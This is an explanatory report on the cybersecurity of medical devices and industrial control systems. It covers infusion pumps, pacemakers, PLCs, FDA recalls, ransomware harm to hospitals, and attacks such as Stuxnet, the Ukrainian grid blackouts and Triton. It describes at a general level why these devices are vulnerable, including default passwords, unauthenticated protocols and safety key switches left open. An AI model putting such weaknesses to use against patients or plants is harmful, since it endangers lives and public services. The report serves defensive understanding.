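# Medical devices and industrial controllers as targets for AI agents

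## What are safety-critical connected devices, and why are they hard to secure?

A safety-critical connected device is a networked device whose failure or misuse can injure people or damage equipment or facilities. Examples include infusion pumps, pacemakers and patient monitors in medicine, and the controllers that run waterworks, power stations and chemical plants in industry. Most of this equipment once worked without a network connection. Manufacturers and owners connected it so that, for example, hospital staff could correct a dosing limit on every pump in the building at once, or one operator could watch many distant pumping stations. Attackers may be able to use the same connections to reach the devices.

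The trade publication DHInsights cites industry estimates of 10 to 15 connected medical devices per hospital bed, or up to 15,000 in a hospital with 1,000 beds. In industry, operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes, as opposed to office information technology (IT). An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of controllers, operator screens and networks that together run an industrial process.

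An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a terminal, to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human direction. Agents matter here because breaking into a device usually takes a long series of small technical steps, and people now give agents that kind of work.

### An infusion pump in a hospital

An infusion pump delivers medicine or nutrients into a patient's body at a set rate. A nurse sets the dose on the pump's own screen, a small processor drives the motor, and sensors detect problems such as a blocked line.

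*Securing Wireless Infusion Pumps in Healthcare Delivery Organizations* (O'Brien, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a safety feature called the drug library, a file of medicines, doses and flow rates that sets an infusion pump's dosing limits. Staff originally loaded this file through a port on each pump, which was a lot of work in a hospital with thousands of pumps. Manufacturers therefore added Wi-Fi and a pump server, a central computer that sends out new drug libraries, delivers software updates and collects records of use. Some systems also pass a prescription from the patient's electronic health record straight to the pump, then write the treatment back into the record.

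Remote connections come in mainly through the server. The manufacturer's technicians use an encrypted link from outside the hospital to repair, configure and update their equipment. O'Brien and colleagues built a laboratory model of a hospital network with pumps from five manufacturers. The pumps could not reach the internet, and every outside connection ran through the server, but the researchers warned that a real hospital network would be more complex. Pumps also have local ports for technical support, which anyone standing close enough can reach.

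More recent designs add another outside party. *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues, 2026) notes that manufacturers increasingly run part of a device's essential function on rented cloud computers. The manufacturer then becomes a partial operator of the device, and may depend on a cloud company that no medical regulator oversees.

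A patient can be harmed by too much of a drug, too little, or a missed or late treatment. Tampering with the drug library would be less direct, since it would only weaken the check that catches a wrong dose.

### A controller at a water plant

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. To keep a storage tank full, for example, a PLC compares a sensor's reading of the water level with a target chosen by an operator, then starts or stops the pump accordingly. Such loops repeat continuously, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, according to the 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security from NIST, the US standards institute.

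The operator sees the level on a screen and can change the target there. If a utility has many sites, a server at a control centre collects readings from each PLC at fixed intervals, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds, over radio, telephone line, cable or satellite. The server also raises alarms and can send new targets back. The utility's office network often has a link to the control centre so that managers can see how the plant is running.

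Outsiders can get in at more than one of these points. Field sites often have their own remote connection so that engineers can diagnose faults without a long drive. The office network is another route to the control centre. A third route is through integrators, the contractors who install and maintain control systems for owners and may keep remote access after the job is done.

Some plants also have a safety system, which is separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when it exceeds set limits. The safety system has its own sensors, logic and means of shutting a valve or cutting power, so it should keep working if the ordinary controller fails. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from all other systems. Some newer designs let it exchange data with the control system, which gives operators more information but removes part of that separation. NIST says the best-known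 type is used mostly in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes, so a small waterworks may well have nothing comparable.

An intruder in the control system could do damage without stopping the pump. NIST's list of possible incidents includes altered alarm thresholds and false readings on the operator's screen, which can lead even a competent operator to do the wrong thing.

### Why office security practice fits badly

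A vulnerability is a flaw in design, code or configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method for using a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw. Offices routinely install patches soon after they appear, restart the machines, run antivirus software, and replace computers after a few years. Almost all of these steps are difficult on a hospital ward or in a pumping station.

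Age is the most obvious difficulty. NIST estimates that a typical office component lasts three to five years, while an operational technology (OT) component lasts 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. Medical hardware often stays active for 10 to 30 years, according to the FBI's *Unpatched and Outdated Medical Devices Provide Cyber Attack Opportunities* (2022), but the manufacturer may stop supporting its software far sooner. Specialists call a device a legacy device if it is still in use but cannot reasonably be protected against current threats. Older devices are more likely to fit this definition, but age alone does not qualify them.

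It is harder to establish how many devices are in this state. The most recent medical figures come from a 2026 survey by RunSafe Security, which sells protection for such devices. The survey covered 551 healthcare professionals in the United States, Britain and Germany, according to Health Data Management's *Providers flex purchasing muscle to buy safer medical devices*. TechTarget reported that nearly 30% said they were operating devices past the end of support, and 44% said they were running such devices with known, unpatched vulnerabilities. The second group should be part of the first, so the two percentages cannot have the same base, and the lower one is safer to use. Forescout's *The Riskiest Devices of 2026* puts legacy versions of Windows at 35% in healthcare, but that figure includes office computers as well as medical equipment.

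All of these numbers come from companies with something to sell. The research organisation MITRE studied legacy devices for the US Food and Drug Administration, and its main finding was that more data was needed on the risk they pose (Al-Faruque, 2023, *Legacy devices report highlights need for data to support future policies*). The evidence on controllers is even vaguer. NIST observes that many OT systems run operating systems that vendors no longer patch, but it does not estimate what share do.

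The second difficulty is that many industrial protocols, the agreed formats in which machines exchange messages, have no authentication, so a controller cannot check who sent a command. These protocols date from a time when only trusted equipment was connected to the network. An attacker on such a network can "impersonate a device or modify a message in transit", according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), quoted by MeriTalk in February 2026. At the water plant, a false command to stop the pump could look exactly like a real one.

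Secure versions of these protocols have existed since the early 2000s. CISA interviewed operators in water, energy, transport, chemicals and food to find out why so few use them. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, the reasons were mostly practical. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the component did. Certain protective messages in electrical systems must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators feared that an older processor could not check a digital signature in that time. They also worried that an expired security certificate would cause a controller to discard a critical safety message. Many mistakenly assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace. But signing a message is enough to prove its origin, and it leaves the content readable. Even if that misunderstanding clears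 up, old equipment will stay in place, and WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) predicts that the industry will be working around insecure protocols for decades.

O'Brien and colleagues found that most wireless infusion pumps come with a default maintenance passcode for the keypad. A hospital that never changes it can't easily withdraw access from an employee who leaves. Similarly, CISA and its partner agencies say that OT products commonly come with weak authentication, insecure default passwords and limited logging. Many plants buy the same products, so an attacker can use one weakness at many sites.

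These devices are also hard to change. Both the vendor and the owner of an industrial controller need to test an update thoroughly before installing it, and the plant may need to be validated again afterwards. A pump is a validated medical device with a fixed configuration, so it may not accept antivirus software, which could also interfere with the pump's work. Chase and colleagues point out that many medical devices have little spare power, memory or computing capacity, which limits the encryption they can run. Some OT vendors withdraw support if an owner installs another company's security product without approval. New flaws also keep appearing in the outside technology that devices rely on. During O'Brien and colleagues' project, researchers published vulnerabilities in the Wi-Fi encryption standard that the team was recommending for pumps.

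Stopping the machine to install a fix can be dangerous. A restart that would delay an office worker by a few minutes can interrupt a drug that a hospital patient needs continuously, so staff have to find a substitute pump or wait. Plant owners often schedule outages days or weeks ahead, because an unplanned halt can damage equipment or cut off a public service. NIST states that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable," and even a sensible access rule can impair safety if it locks an operator out of the screen during an emergency.

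Security also depends on who owns the equipment, though the evidence for this is thinner. Most of the operators CISA interviewed found digital certificates difficult to manage and needed help from outside firms. Five US agencies warned in the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that owners who depend on integrators may not realise that their controllers are exposed to the internet. Neither source gives the number of owners without their own security staff. Small utilities are probably overrepresented among them, since a town waterworks has few employees.

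Owners who cannot fix a device can still add protections around it, which specialists call compensating controls. The most common is segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones and restricting traffic between them. In O'Brien and colleagues' model hospital, the pumps had their own zone, separate from the office computers and the visitors' Wi-Fi.

### Four levels of evidence

Reports about these devices often use the word "attack" for a flaw listed in a database, a laboratory demonstration or an injury to a patient, though these support very different conclusions about risk.

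| Level | What someone has established | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Published vulnerability | A product or a site has a flaw | Whether anyone can make use of it |
| Demonstrated exploit | The flaw works against a device, usually in a laboratory | Whether an outsider could get that far on a working network |
| Intrusion | An outsider got into a working system | Whether the outsider could, or meant to, disturb the physical process |
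| Physical harm | A person or a piece of plant suffered damage as a result | How easily it could happen elsewhere |

The largest numbers tend to come from the top row. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined data on more than 200,000 infusion pumps on customers' networks and found that 75% had at least one known vulnerability or security alert. This finding is not evidence that anyone had tampered with a dose. A site can be weak for a long time without attracting an intruder, or at least without anyone detecting one. CISA (2025) reported that its specialists searched a critical-infrastructure organisation for signs of compromise and found weaknesses but no malicious activity. The first remedy it listed was to stop storing passwords in readable text.

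The Siemens warning of August 2026 belongs further down the table. According to the NSA and its partners, attackers used AI to help write their exploits, got into poorly protected controllers, and read and changed data in them. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably scouting and preparing for later disruption. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also describes reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attack. This is evidence that human attackers broke into controllers with AI's help, but not that an agent ran the operation or that a plant was harmed.

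The boundary between intrusion and harm is least clear in hospitals, because an attack can delay care without touching a medical device. Chase and colleagues recount how ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the victim pays, struck the cloud services of the radiotherapy company Elekta and affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities. In the RunSafe survey, 80% of respondents who had experienced a cyberattack reported a moderate or significant effect on patient care, ranging from longer stays to staff doing the machines' usual work by hand. Respondents reported these disruptions themselves, and a longer stay does not necessarily mean a worse outcome for the patient.

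## What does the public record show about flaws in medical devices?

Most public knowledge of insecure medical devices comes from official notices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues safety warnings and oversees recalls, while CISA publishes technical advisories about individual flaws. Manufacturers use recalls to remove products from use, but also to deliver repairs, software updates or new instructions. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes and reserves Class 1 for products that could cause serious injury or death.

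None of the notices discussed here reports an injury from a deliberate attack on a device. Evidence of patient harm is much stronger for attacks that shut down the hospital computers around the devices.

### Hospira's Symbiq pump, 2015

On 31 July 2015 the FDA urged hospitals and nursing homes to stop using Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Hospira Symbiq Infusion System* (2015), an intruder on a hospital's network could take control of a pump and change the dose, giving a patient too much or too little of a drug.

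Billy Rios, an independent researcher, found a flaw in Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump, and Kyle Kamke of the company Ramparts helped demonstrate it. The pump exposed a function that should have been inaccessible, and an intruder with high-level access could use it to make the pump operate in ways its designers didn't intend. The attack also depended on other flaws that were already public. CISA's *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015) rated the required skill as medium. Neither the FDA nor Hospira knew of any harm to a patient or any intrusion at a working hospital.

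According to a summary by the law firm Mintz, *Drug Pumps Are Vulnerable to Hacking, FDA Warns* (2015), only hospitals in the United States and Canada used the Symbiq, and Hospira had not disclosed how many were still in service. The number of pumps at risk is therefore unknown. Hospira had announced in 2013 that it would retire the pump, for unrelated reasons, and planned to have it off the market by December 2015. This probably made the FDA's advice easier to give, because hospitals already needed a replacement. However, other companies were still selling the Symbiq when the FDA issued its warning.

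Hospitals that could not switch at once could disconnect their pumps from the network. This would block a remote attack that nobody had yet seen, but staff would have to update the drug library on each pump by hand, and the FDA cautioned that they could easily make mistakes typing in the entries. Hospira also offered a software update that closed some of the routes into the pump for its last few months.

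### The pacemaker update of 2017

In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm betting on a fall in St. Jude Medical's share price, published a report alleging security flaws in the company's heart devices. St. Jude disputed the claims and sued for defamation (The Washington Times, 2017). Abbott then bought St. Jude, and a year after the report the FDA approved a fix for flaws in St. Jude's pacemakers. About 465,000 of the affected pacemakers were in patients in the United States, and there were no known reports of harm (American Hospital Association, 2017).

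CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) credits the security company MedSec with finding three flaws. The most serious let a nearby attacker bypass authentication and change the pacemaker's settings. The second let an attacker drain the battery by repeatedly waking the device's radio. The third affected only the older models, which sent patient information without encryption. Researchers had publicly demonstrated exploits but not released the code. An attacker would have needed a high level of skill and to be within radio range of the patient.

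The fix was an update to the firmware, the software embedded in the pacemaker. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* (2017) noted that the FDA treated the update as a recall, specifically a "corrective action". Neither the FDA nor Abbott recommended removing pacemakers as a precaution. Patients had to visit a clinic, where staff installed the update in about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in backup mode.

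During those three minutes, the update could fail, erase the patient's settings or, in rare cases, stop the pacemaker from working at all. Abbott told doctors in a letter that the chance of complete failure was 0.003%, according to Symmetrical Data Security (2017). If all 465,000 American patients had taken the update, that rate would imply about 14 complete failures.

Nobody had a comparable figure for the risk of waiting. As a rough guide, if the update removed the threat entirely and a successful attack were as bad as a failed update, the update would be worthwhile for a patient whose chance of a successful attack over the pacemaker's remaining life was more than 3 in 100,000. With no known attacks, a doctor had little basis for saying whether the real chance was higher or lower.

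A failed update is easier to handle than an attack, though, because it happens in a clinic, in front of someone who can respond, while an attack could happen anywhere. This favours updating, especially if the clinic prepares for trouble. Abbott's medical advisers suggested that patients who depend on their pacemaker for every heartbeat be updated where staff could provide temporary pacing and replace the device. They also told doctors to consider the pacemaker's age. A patient due for a replacement soon would have less to gain, because every affected model made from 28 August 2017 came with the new firmware.

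Many doctors had never had to judge whether to fix a cyber threat when the fix itself posed some risk to patients. Stephanie Domas of the research institute Battelle told Fox Business, in *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*, that this was the first time the question had really become pressing. Abbott would not tell Fox Business how many patients had received the update.

A later study found that 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit and that none of their pacemakers stopped pacing, according to *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*. The absence of such failures is reassuring, but it is a weak test of Abbott's estimated complete-failure rate of 0.003%, or about one in 33,000 updates. *Forensic, legal, and clinical aspects of deaths associated with implanted cardiac devices*, a medical review, cites smaller problems, including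 cases in which clinicians had trouble reading a pacemaker after a firmware update. The review still calls such updates necessary.

Abbott's update for implanted defibrillators, which the FDA announced in April 2018, involved an easier decision because it could help patients even if no one ever attacked their devices. Some of these defibrillators had a battery defect that could drain them quickly and leave a patient without a life-saving shock. The update fixed security flaws and added a vibrating alert for sudden battery loss, according to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, a review of FDA communications. Doctors could switch off the radio in defibrillators that could not take the update.

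Clinic equipment could also be vulnerable. In October 2018 the FDA warned about flaws in two models of Medtronic programmer, the machine that clinics use to update the software in implanted heart devices. The programmers normally downloaded that software over a Medtronic network, and this route for delivering fixes was itself flawed.

### Devices that no update could fix

In June 2019 Medtronic recalled its MiniMed 508 and MiniMed Paradigm insulin pumps, which used radio to communicate with accessories such as glucose meters and remote controls. According to the FDA's notice, someone nearby could also connect to a pump and change its settings. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and too little can lead to a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. Medtronic identified about 4,000 patients in the United States who might be using the pumps. The FDA had no confirmed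 reports of harm.

Medtronic could not adequately secure the pumps with a software update, so it offered patients newer models. Some patients did not want to switch. They had sought out the older pumps because the open radio link that made them vulnerable also let patients build their own automated insulin systems, in which a small computer adjusts the dose from glucose readings. These patients had to weigh the risk of a hypothetical attack against better daily control of their blood sugar.

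In April 2025, Baxter permanently withdrew its Life2000 ventilator after its own testing found a security flaw that could let someone with physical access change the treatment settings or read the data. The FDA's *Recall Alert* warned that the ventilator might then fail to deliver air properly. The recall covered 4,881 units worldwide, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Welch Allyn Life2000* (2025), and Baxter had reported no serious injuries or deaths.

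The FDA gave the Life2000 ventilator recall its most serious classification even though an attacker would need physical access to the device. This makes sense because the ventilator keeps people breathing, often at home, where visitors may come and go. Baxter told patients not to leave it unattended in public or unsecured places, and to arrange a replacement before sending theirs back, since losing the ventilator could be far more dangerous than keeping it for a few more days.

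### The Contec monitor and the question of intent

Few of these cases raised suspicion that a manufacturer had planted a flaw on purpose. The exception is the CMS8000, a bedside monitor from the Chinese company Contec that displays vital signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen. On 30 January 2025, CISA and the FDA warned hospitals about three vulnerabilities in it. The monitor was also sold under the Epsimed brand (Jennings, 2025, *CISA/FDA Warn*).

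One flaw could let an attacker take control of the monitor or crash it. The other two concerned an internet address written permanently into the software. The monitor could send patient data to that address and download and run files from it. CISA called this a backdoor, a hidden way around a product's normal security.

CISA rejected the idea that the function was a clumsy way of delivering updates. An ordinary update system checks that files are genuine and tracks versions, and this function did neither. The address also belonged to a university with no apparent link to a medical manufacturer or hospital.

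Researchers at the security company Claroty examined the monitor and disagreed, concluding that the cause was more likely to be insecure design than a deliberately hidden backdoor. The product's manuals list the same address as the setting for a central monitoring station inside the hospital. On this reading, the developers copied an example address into the software without considering that it belonged to someone else on the public internet.

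The manuals are strong evidence that the channel was not meant to be secret, because a company is unlikely to print a hidden channel's address in its instructions. They do not rule out bad intent, and an outside analyst can rarely prove what a programmer had in mind. Intent matters when deciding whether to trust Contec's other products, but it makes little difference to a hospital that owns the monitor, because patient data could leave the building and unchecked files could come in either way.

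The FDA told hospitals that relied on the monitor's remote functions to unplug it and use another product. Other hospitals could keep using it as a local display if they disabled its network connections. The agency knew of no injuries, deaths or security incidents linked to the flaws.

### The cases of 2026

The 2026 advisories also cover products that neither run a pump nor connect to a wire in the heart. In May, CISA warned about the Frontier X2, a wearable heart monitor that sends readings to a phone by Bluetooth. According to CISA's *Fourth Frontier Frontier X Mobile Application, Frontier X2* (2026), the monitor did not check who was connecting to it, so someone within Bluetooth range could start or stop a recording or make the monitor unavailable. The phone app had a similar weakness and could accept false heart and breathing rates from a device posing as the monitor.

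CISA gave the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and warned of possible patient harm. But the Frontier X2 monitor does not deliver treatment, so a false reading would mainly hurt someone by leading them or their doctor to a bad decision. The attack would not work over the internet, and CISA had no reports of anyone attempting it. The advisory covered every version of the monitor, but the number in use is not public. When CISA published its warning, the manufacturer, Fourth Frontier, was still working on a fix.

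NIST's *CVE-2026-5768 Detail* (2026), the entry for this flaw in the US vulnerability database, uses CISA's description and gives no severity score from NIST, so it is not independent confirmation. Several official pages about a flaw are often based on a single report by one or two researchers.

IntelePACS, a system from Intelerad that hospitals use to store and view medical images, was recalled in November 2026. According to *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026), an attacker could take over an administrator's session, alter or delete images and lock out the staff. Intelerad told hospitals to restrict access while it developed patches. The FDA put the recall in Class 2, its middle category, which covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm or have only a remote chance of causing serious harm. Yesil does not give the number of systems affected or mention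 any injuries.

Imaging software accounts for several other recent recalls:

- GE HealthCare recalled its Centricity Universal Viewer and related products in 2025 because outsiders could discover the login details for service staff, according to the FDA. An attacker could have used these to manipulate patient data.
- A second Centricity recall followed in 2026, this time because the software could expose users' login details on their own workstations, according to the FDA. It covered more than 2,000 units worldwide, as reported by Murphy, in *'Cybersecurity vulnerability' spurs FDA recall of GE HealthCare image viewers*.
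- GE HealthCare also recalled 24 CT scanners in the United States over an authentication flaw in a connected server, according to Iversen (2026), in *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability*.

These flaws could still affect treatment, because a surgeon or cancer specialist may rely on an altered scan or be delayed by a deleted one. But a doctor looks at the scan before treating the patient and may notice that something is wrong, which is less likely when a pump silently changes its dose.

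Regulators prompt some recalls. Edan Diagnostics recalled its iM3 vital signs monitor after the FDA wrote to the company about possible security problems in several of its devices, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1143-2026*. Medtronic's MyCareLink is a home monitor that collects data from a patient's implanted heart device. CISA's *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor* (2025) lists an empty password and unencrypted stored data among its flaws. Medtronic (2025) disclosed the problem in July 2025 and released the last of its security updates in May 2026, more than nine months later.

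Many of these products have weak authentication, like the industrial protocols described earlier, or leave passwords where others can find them. Attackers can exploit these flaws without sophisticated methods. The public record includes only flaws that a researcher, manufacturer or regulator happened to find and publish, so it cannot show how common each kind is across all devices.

### Harm that came through hospital IT

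On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware reached England's National Health Service (NHS). It spread by itself between Windows computers that lacked a patch Microsoft had released two months earlier. Nobody had aimed it specifically at hospitals. The National Audit Office (2017) found in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* that it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the total was more than 19,000. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

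WannaCry also infected about 1% of the NHS's diagnostic devices, and trusts disconnected other machines as a precaution. The infections show that malware can disable a medical device even if the malware's author doesn't know the device exists. There was no sign that WannaCry changed a dose or a setting.

Ghafur and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, compared hospital records from the week of the attack with records from ordinary weeks. Admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6%, and the lost activity was worth £5.9 million. The researchers found no increase in deaths, but cautioned that mortality is a crude measure of harm because it misses late cancer diagnoses and disabling injuries. One week is also a short period in which to detect a small change in the death rate.

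American studies of longer and more severe attacks suggest the opposite. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, combined a database of ransomware attacks on hospitals with claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They focused on patients already in hospital when an attack began. Hospitals under attack turn new patients away, and those they still admit may be sicker than usual, so in a simple comparison of death rates before and after an attack, a change in the mix of patients could look like an effect of the attack.

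"Hacked to Pieces? The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients" found that deaths among Medicare patients already in hospital when an attack began rose from roughly 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. It estimates that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The full toll could be higher because the estimate leaves out younger people, patients with other insurance and anyone who suffered because an ambulance had to travel further. The figure is a statistical estimate of excess deaths, so it cannot identify any one patient whom an attack killed. It also assumes that the attacked hospitals would otherwise have followed the same trend as the comparison hospitals.

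A ransomware attack on one hospital can also disrupt others nearby. Ransomware struck Scripps Health in San Diego in May 2021. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff et al., 2023) reports that at two neighbouring emergency departments, ambulance arrivals rose by about a third, patients waited longer, and confirmed strokes increased from 22 to 47. The increase in strokes came from patients who would otherwise have gone to Scripps, not from the attack causing more strokes.

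A further study of the same attack, *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes at Untargeted, Adjacent Hospitals* (2024), covers 78 cardiac arrests at two neighbouring hospitals. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% before the attack to 4.5% during it, then returned to 41% afterwards. The recovery is consistent with the attack having caused the drop. But with so few patients, a handful of different outcomes would change the percentages considerably. The patients who arrived during the attack may also have differed from those who came before and after.

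Linking an attack to one person's death is harder. In September 2020 a woman in Germany died after ransomware forced Düsseldorf's university hospital to turn away emergency patients and an ambulance took her to another city. Prosecutors opened a homicide investigation but later dropped it because they could not show that the delay had caused her death. In London, criminals attacked the pathology company Synnovis in June 2024 and disrupted blood testing for several hospitals. A year later King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

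The London case is the clearest official link between a cyberattack and a patient's death, and it involved a laboratory's computers. Together, the studies give good reason to believe that ransomware has killed patients, although the number is uncertain.

### Has anyone been injured by a deliberate device hack?

There is no publicly confirmed case of injury from deliberate tampering with a medical device. Fornell (2017), in *Abbott, St. Jude Medical Fixes Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of its Pacemakers, ICDs*, reported no known unauthorised access to a patient's implant. DAIC's *Can Your Cardiac Device Be Hacked?* (2018) says a council of heart specialists found the same for implanted heart devices in general. Official notices since then have not confirmed any such injury.

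When the FDA writes that it is "not aware" of any harm, that is weaker than evidence that no such injury has happened, because someone would have had to suspect tampering, look for it and report it. Many devices would leave an investigator little evidence. A CISA advisory from November 2024 listed insufficient logging among the flaws in the Life2000 ventilator. The ventilator and the computer used to service it did not keep the records needed to detect an attack or examine it afterwards.

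During the recall, Baxter offered to check the settings of any ventilator that a stranger might have handled. This check would find a setting that was still wrong, but it might miss one that someone had changed and then restored. Without a reliable log, the company also could not easily tell whether an attacker or a careless member of staff had changed a setting.

The patient's symptoms may not help identify an attack either. According to the forensic review of deaths among people with heart implants, a malfunctioning pacemaker usually does not kill, and may cause dizziness or chest pain. Doctors see these complaints every day and would rarely suspect an attack. If a patient dies after an overdose from an infusion pump, the cause may have been a typing error, a mechanical fault or tampering, and investigators have good reason to consider tampering last.

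Ordinary faults are much easier to notice than a secretly altered dose, which produces no error message. In October 2026 the FDA issued an alert about Philips's Lumify, a portable ultrasound scanner that plugs into a phone or tablet. Because of a software error, the app could demand that users register the scanner again, which was impossible without a phone signal or Wi-Fi. Ambulance crews and others working away from hospitals could therefore be unable to scan a patient. Philips had reported eight serious injuries and four deaths in connection with the problem, according to Newsroom America's *FDA Early Alert* (2026). These reports do not prove that the fault caused the deaths, but users knew at once that their scanner had failed and had a reason to report it.

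When device logs are weak, an attack on a single patient could easily go unnoticed, especially if the attacker knew the patient and had access to the room. Staff would almost certainly notice if dozens of pumps in one hospital started giving wrong doses on the same day, even if they could not immediately explain it. The absence of any such report is therefore fairly good evidence against a large attack on patients through their devices, but much weaker evidence against isolated cases.

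Better investigation would reduce the uncertainty. In 2018 the FDA proposed a board of experts who could examine a device in the field after a suspected or confirmed compromise. The experts would still need the hospital to preserve the device, and they would need the device to have recorded what happened. If a hospital resets a faulty pump and returns it to the ward, it may erase the only evidence.

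## What have attacks on industrial control systems done so far?

Industry has a much clearer record of deliberate tampering than medicine does. Since about 2009, attackers have destroyed centrifuges, blacked out parts of Ukraine, shut down a petrochemical plant and stopped pumps at town waterworks. No one has confirmed an injury from any of these attacks. Investigators have established that attackers used AI in the Siemens intrusions of 2026 and in one in Monterrey, Mexico, but they have not established this for the attacks above.

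### Stuxnet, 2010

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. A security company in Belarus found it in June 2010, when it had probably done most of its damage. Its target was almost certainly Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control network had no connection to the internet. The worm probably got in on a removable drive, which an employee or contractor may have unknowingly carried in.

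PLCs at Natanz controlled the speed of centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate one form of uranium from another. The Stuxnet worm occasionally changed the speed, which strained the machines, while sending the operators recorded readings from normal operation. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The staff would have seen an unusually high failure rate with no obvious cause.

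Probably only a state had the resources to build Stuxnet. The security company Symantec estimated that five to ten core programmers spent about six months on the code, not counting testers and managers, and later traced an early version to 2005. The attackers also used several Windows flaws that Microsoft did not know about, and they knew in detail how the target plant had arranged its equipment. Most independent analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it.

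Because the plant was isolated, the developers of the Stuxnet worm had to design it to work without anyone steering it. The worm got in, and it was built to target a very specific arrangement of machines. It spread to roughly 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, and did no known physical damage at sites without that arrangement.

### The Ukrainian grid, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers with a live connection to three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies took over operators' screens and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also disabled equipment that relayed commands to the substations, so the companies could not restore power from the control room. The attackers had entered the companies' office networks at least six months earlier, after staff opened infected email attachments, and had used the time to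 collect passwords and study the control systems.

The attackers needed only a password to get from the office network into the control network, and a second identity check might have stopped them there. Engineers could still work the breakers by hand, so they drove to the substations and restored power within about six hours, but the companies lacked full remote control for months.

The second attack, on 17 December 2016, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time the attackers used malware that could send switching commands directly to grid equipment, so nobody had to operate the screens. Dragos, an industrial security company, argued in 2019 that the blackout was only meant to be the first step. The malware also tried to disable protective relays, which cut the current when it becomes dangerous, but a programming mistake stopped this from working. Had it worked, engineers rushing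 to restore power could have damaged the grid themselves. If Dragos is right, the attackers were counting on Ukraine to restore power quickly by hand, and the grid escaped serious damage partly by luck.

In 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included both blackouts.

### Triton, 2017

The attackers behind Triton targeted the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Disabling a safety system removes the last automatic protection against an accident, though it does not cause one. The attackers could then have caused an accident through the ordinary control system, or waited for a natural fault to cause one.

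Neither happened, because the attackers' code malfunctioned. In June and again in August 2017, the safety controllers detected a fault and shut the process down, as designed. Engineers treated the first shutdown as an ordinary breakdown, and investigators found the malware only after the second.

Several safeguards had failed before that. The attackers had moved from the office network to the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. Each controller had a physical key switch that blocks changes to its program when set to the running position, but staff had left the switch in the programming position.

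The security company FireEye, which investigated the attack, found that the intruders had spent almost a year in the plant's network before they reached that workstation. They also had to work out the manufacturer's unpublished protocol. In 2020, the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute for its part in the malware.

### Aliquippa and the Polish energy sites

On 25 November 2023, a controller at the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, in Pennsylvania, began displaying an anti-Israel message. The controller regulated water pressure for two townships. Staff shut it off and ran the pumps by hand, and customers did not lose water. According to TechRadar, CISA said at the time that controllers like this one were exposed to the internet and still had their default passwords.

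The group responsible, CyberAv3ngers, has links to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It probably had no particular interest in Aliquippa. The controller there was made by Unitronics, an Israeli company, and the group was attacking that brand wherever it could reach it. Attacking each site probably took a few hours at most.

In the Unitronics campaign, attackers compromised at least 75 devices and replaced working control programs with their own code, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). A controller can't do its job without its program, so the campaign did more than the vandalism that press accounts usually describe.

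On 29 December 2025, attackers used similar weaknesses against much more important sites in Poland. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, reported that they hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The attackers were trying to destroy equipment and data. At the farms, they corrupted the software of controllers and communication devices. Grid operators lost their remote links to the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

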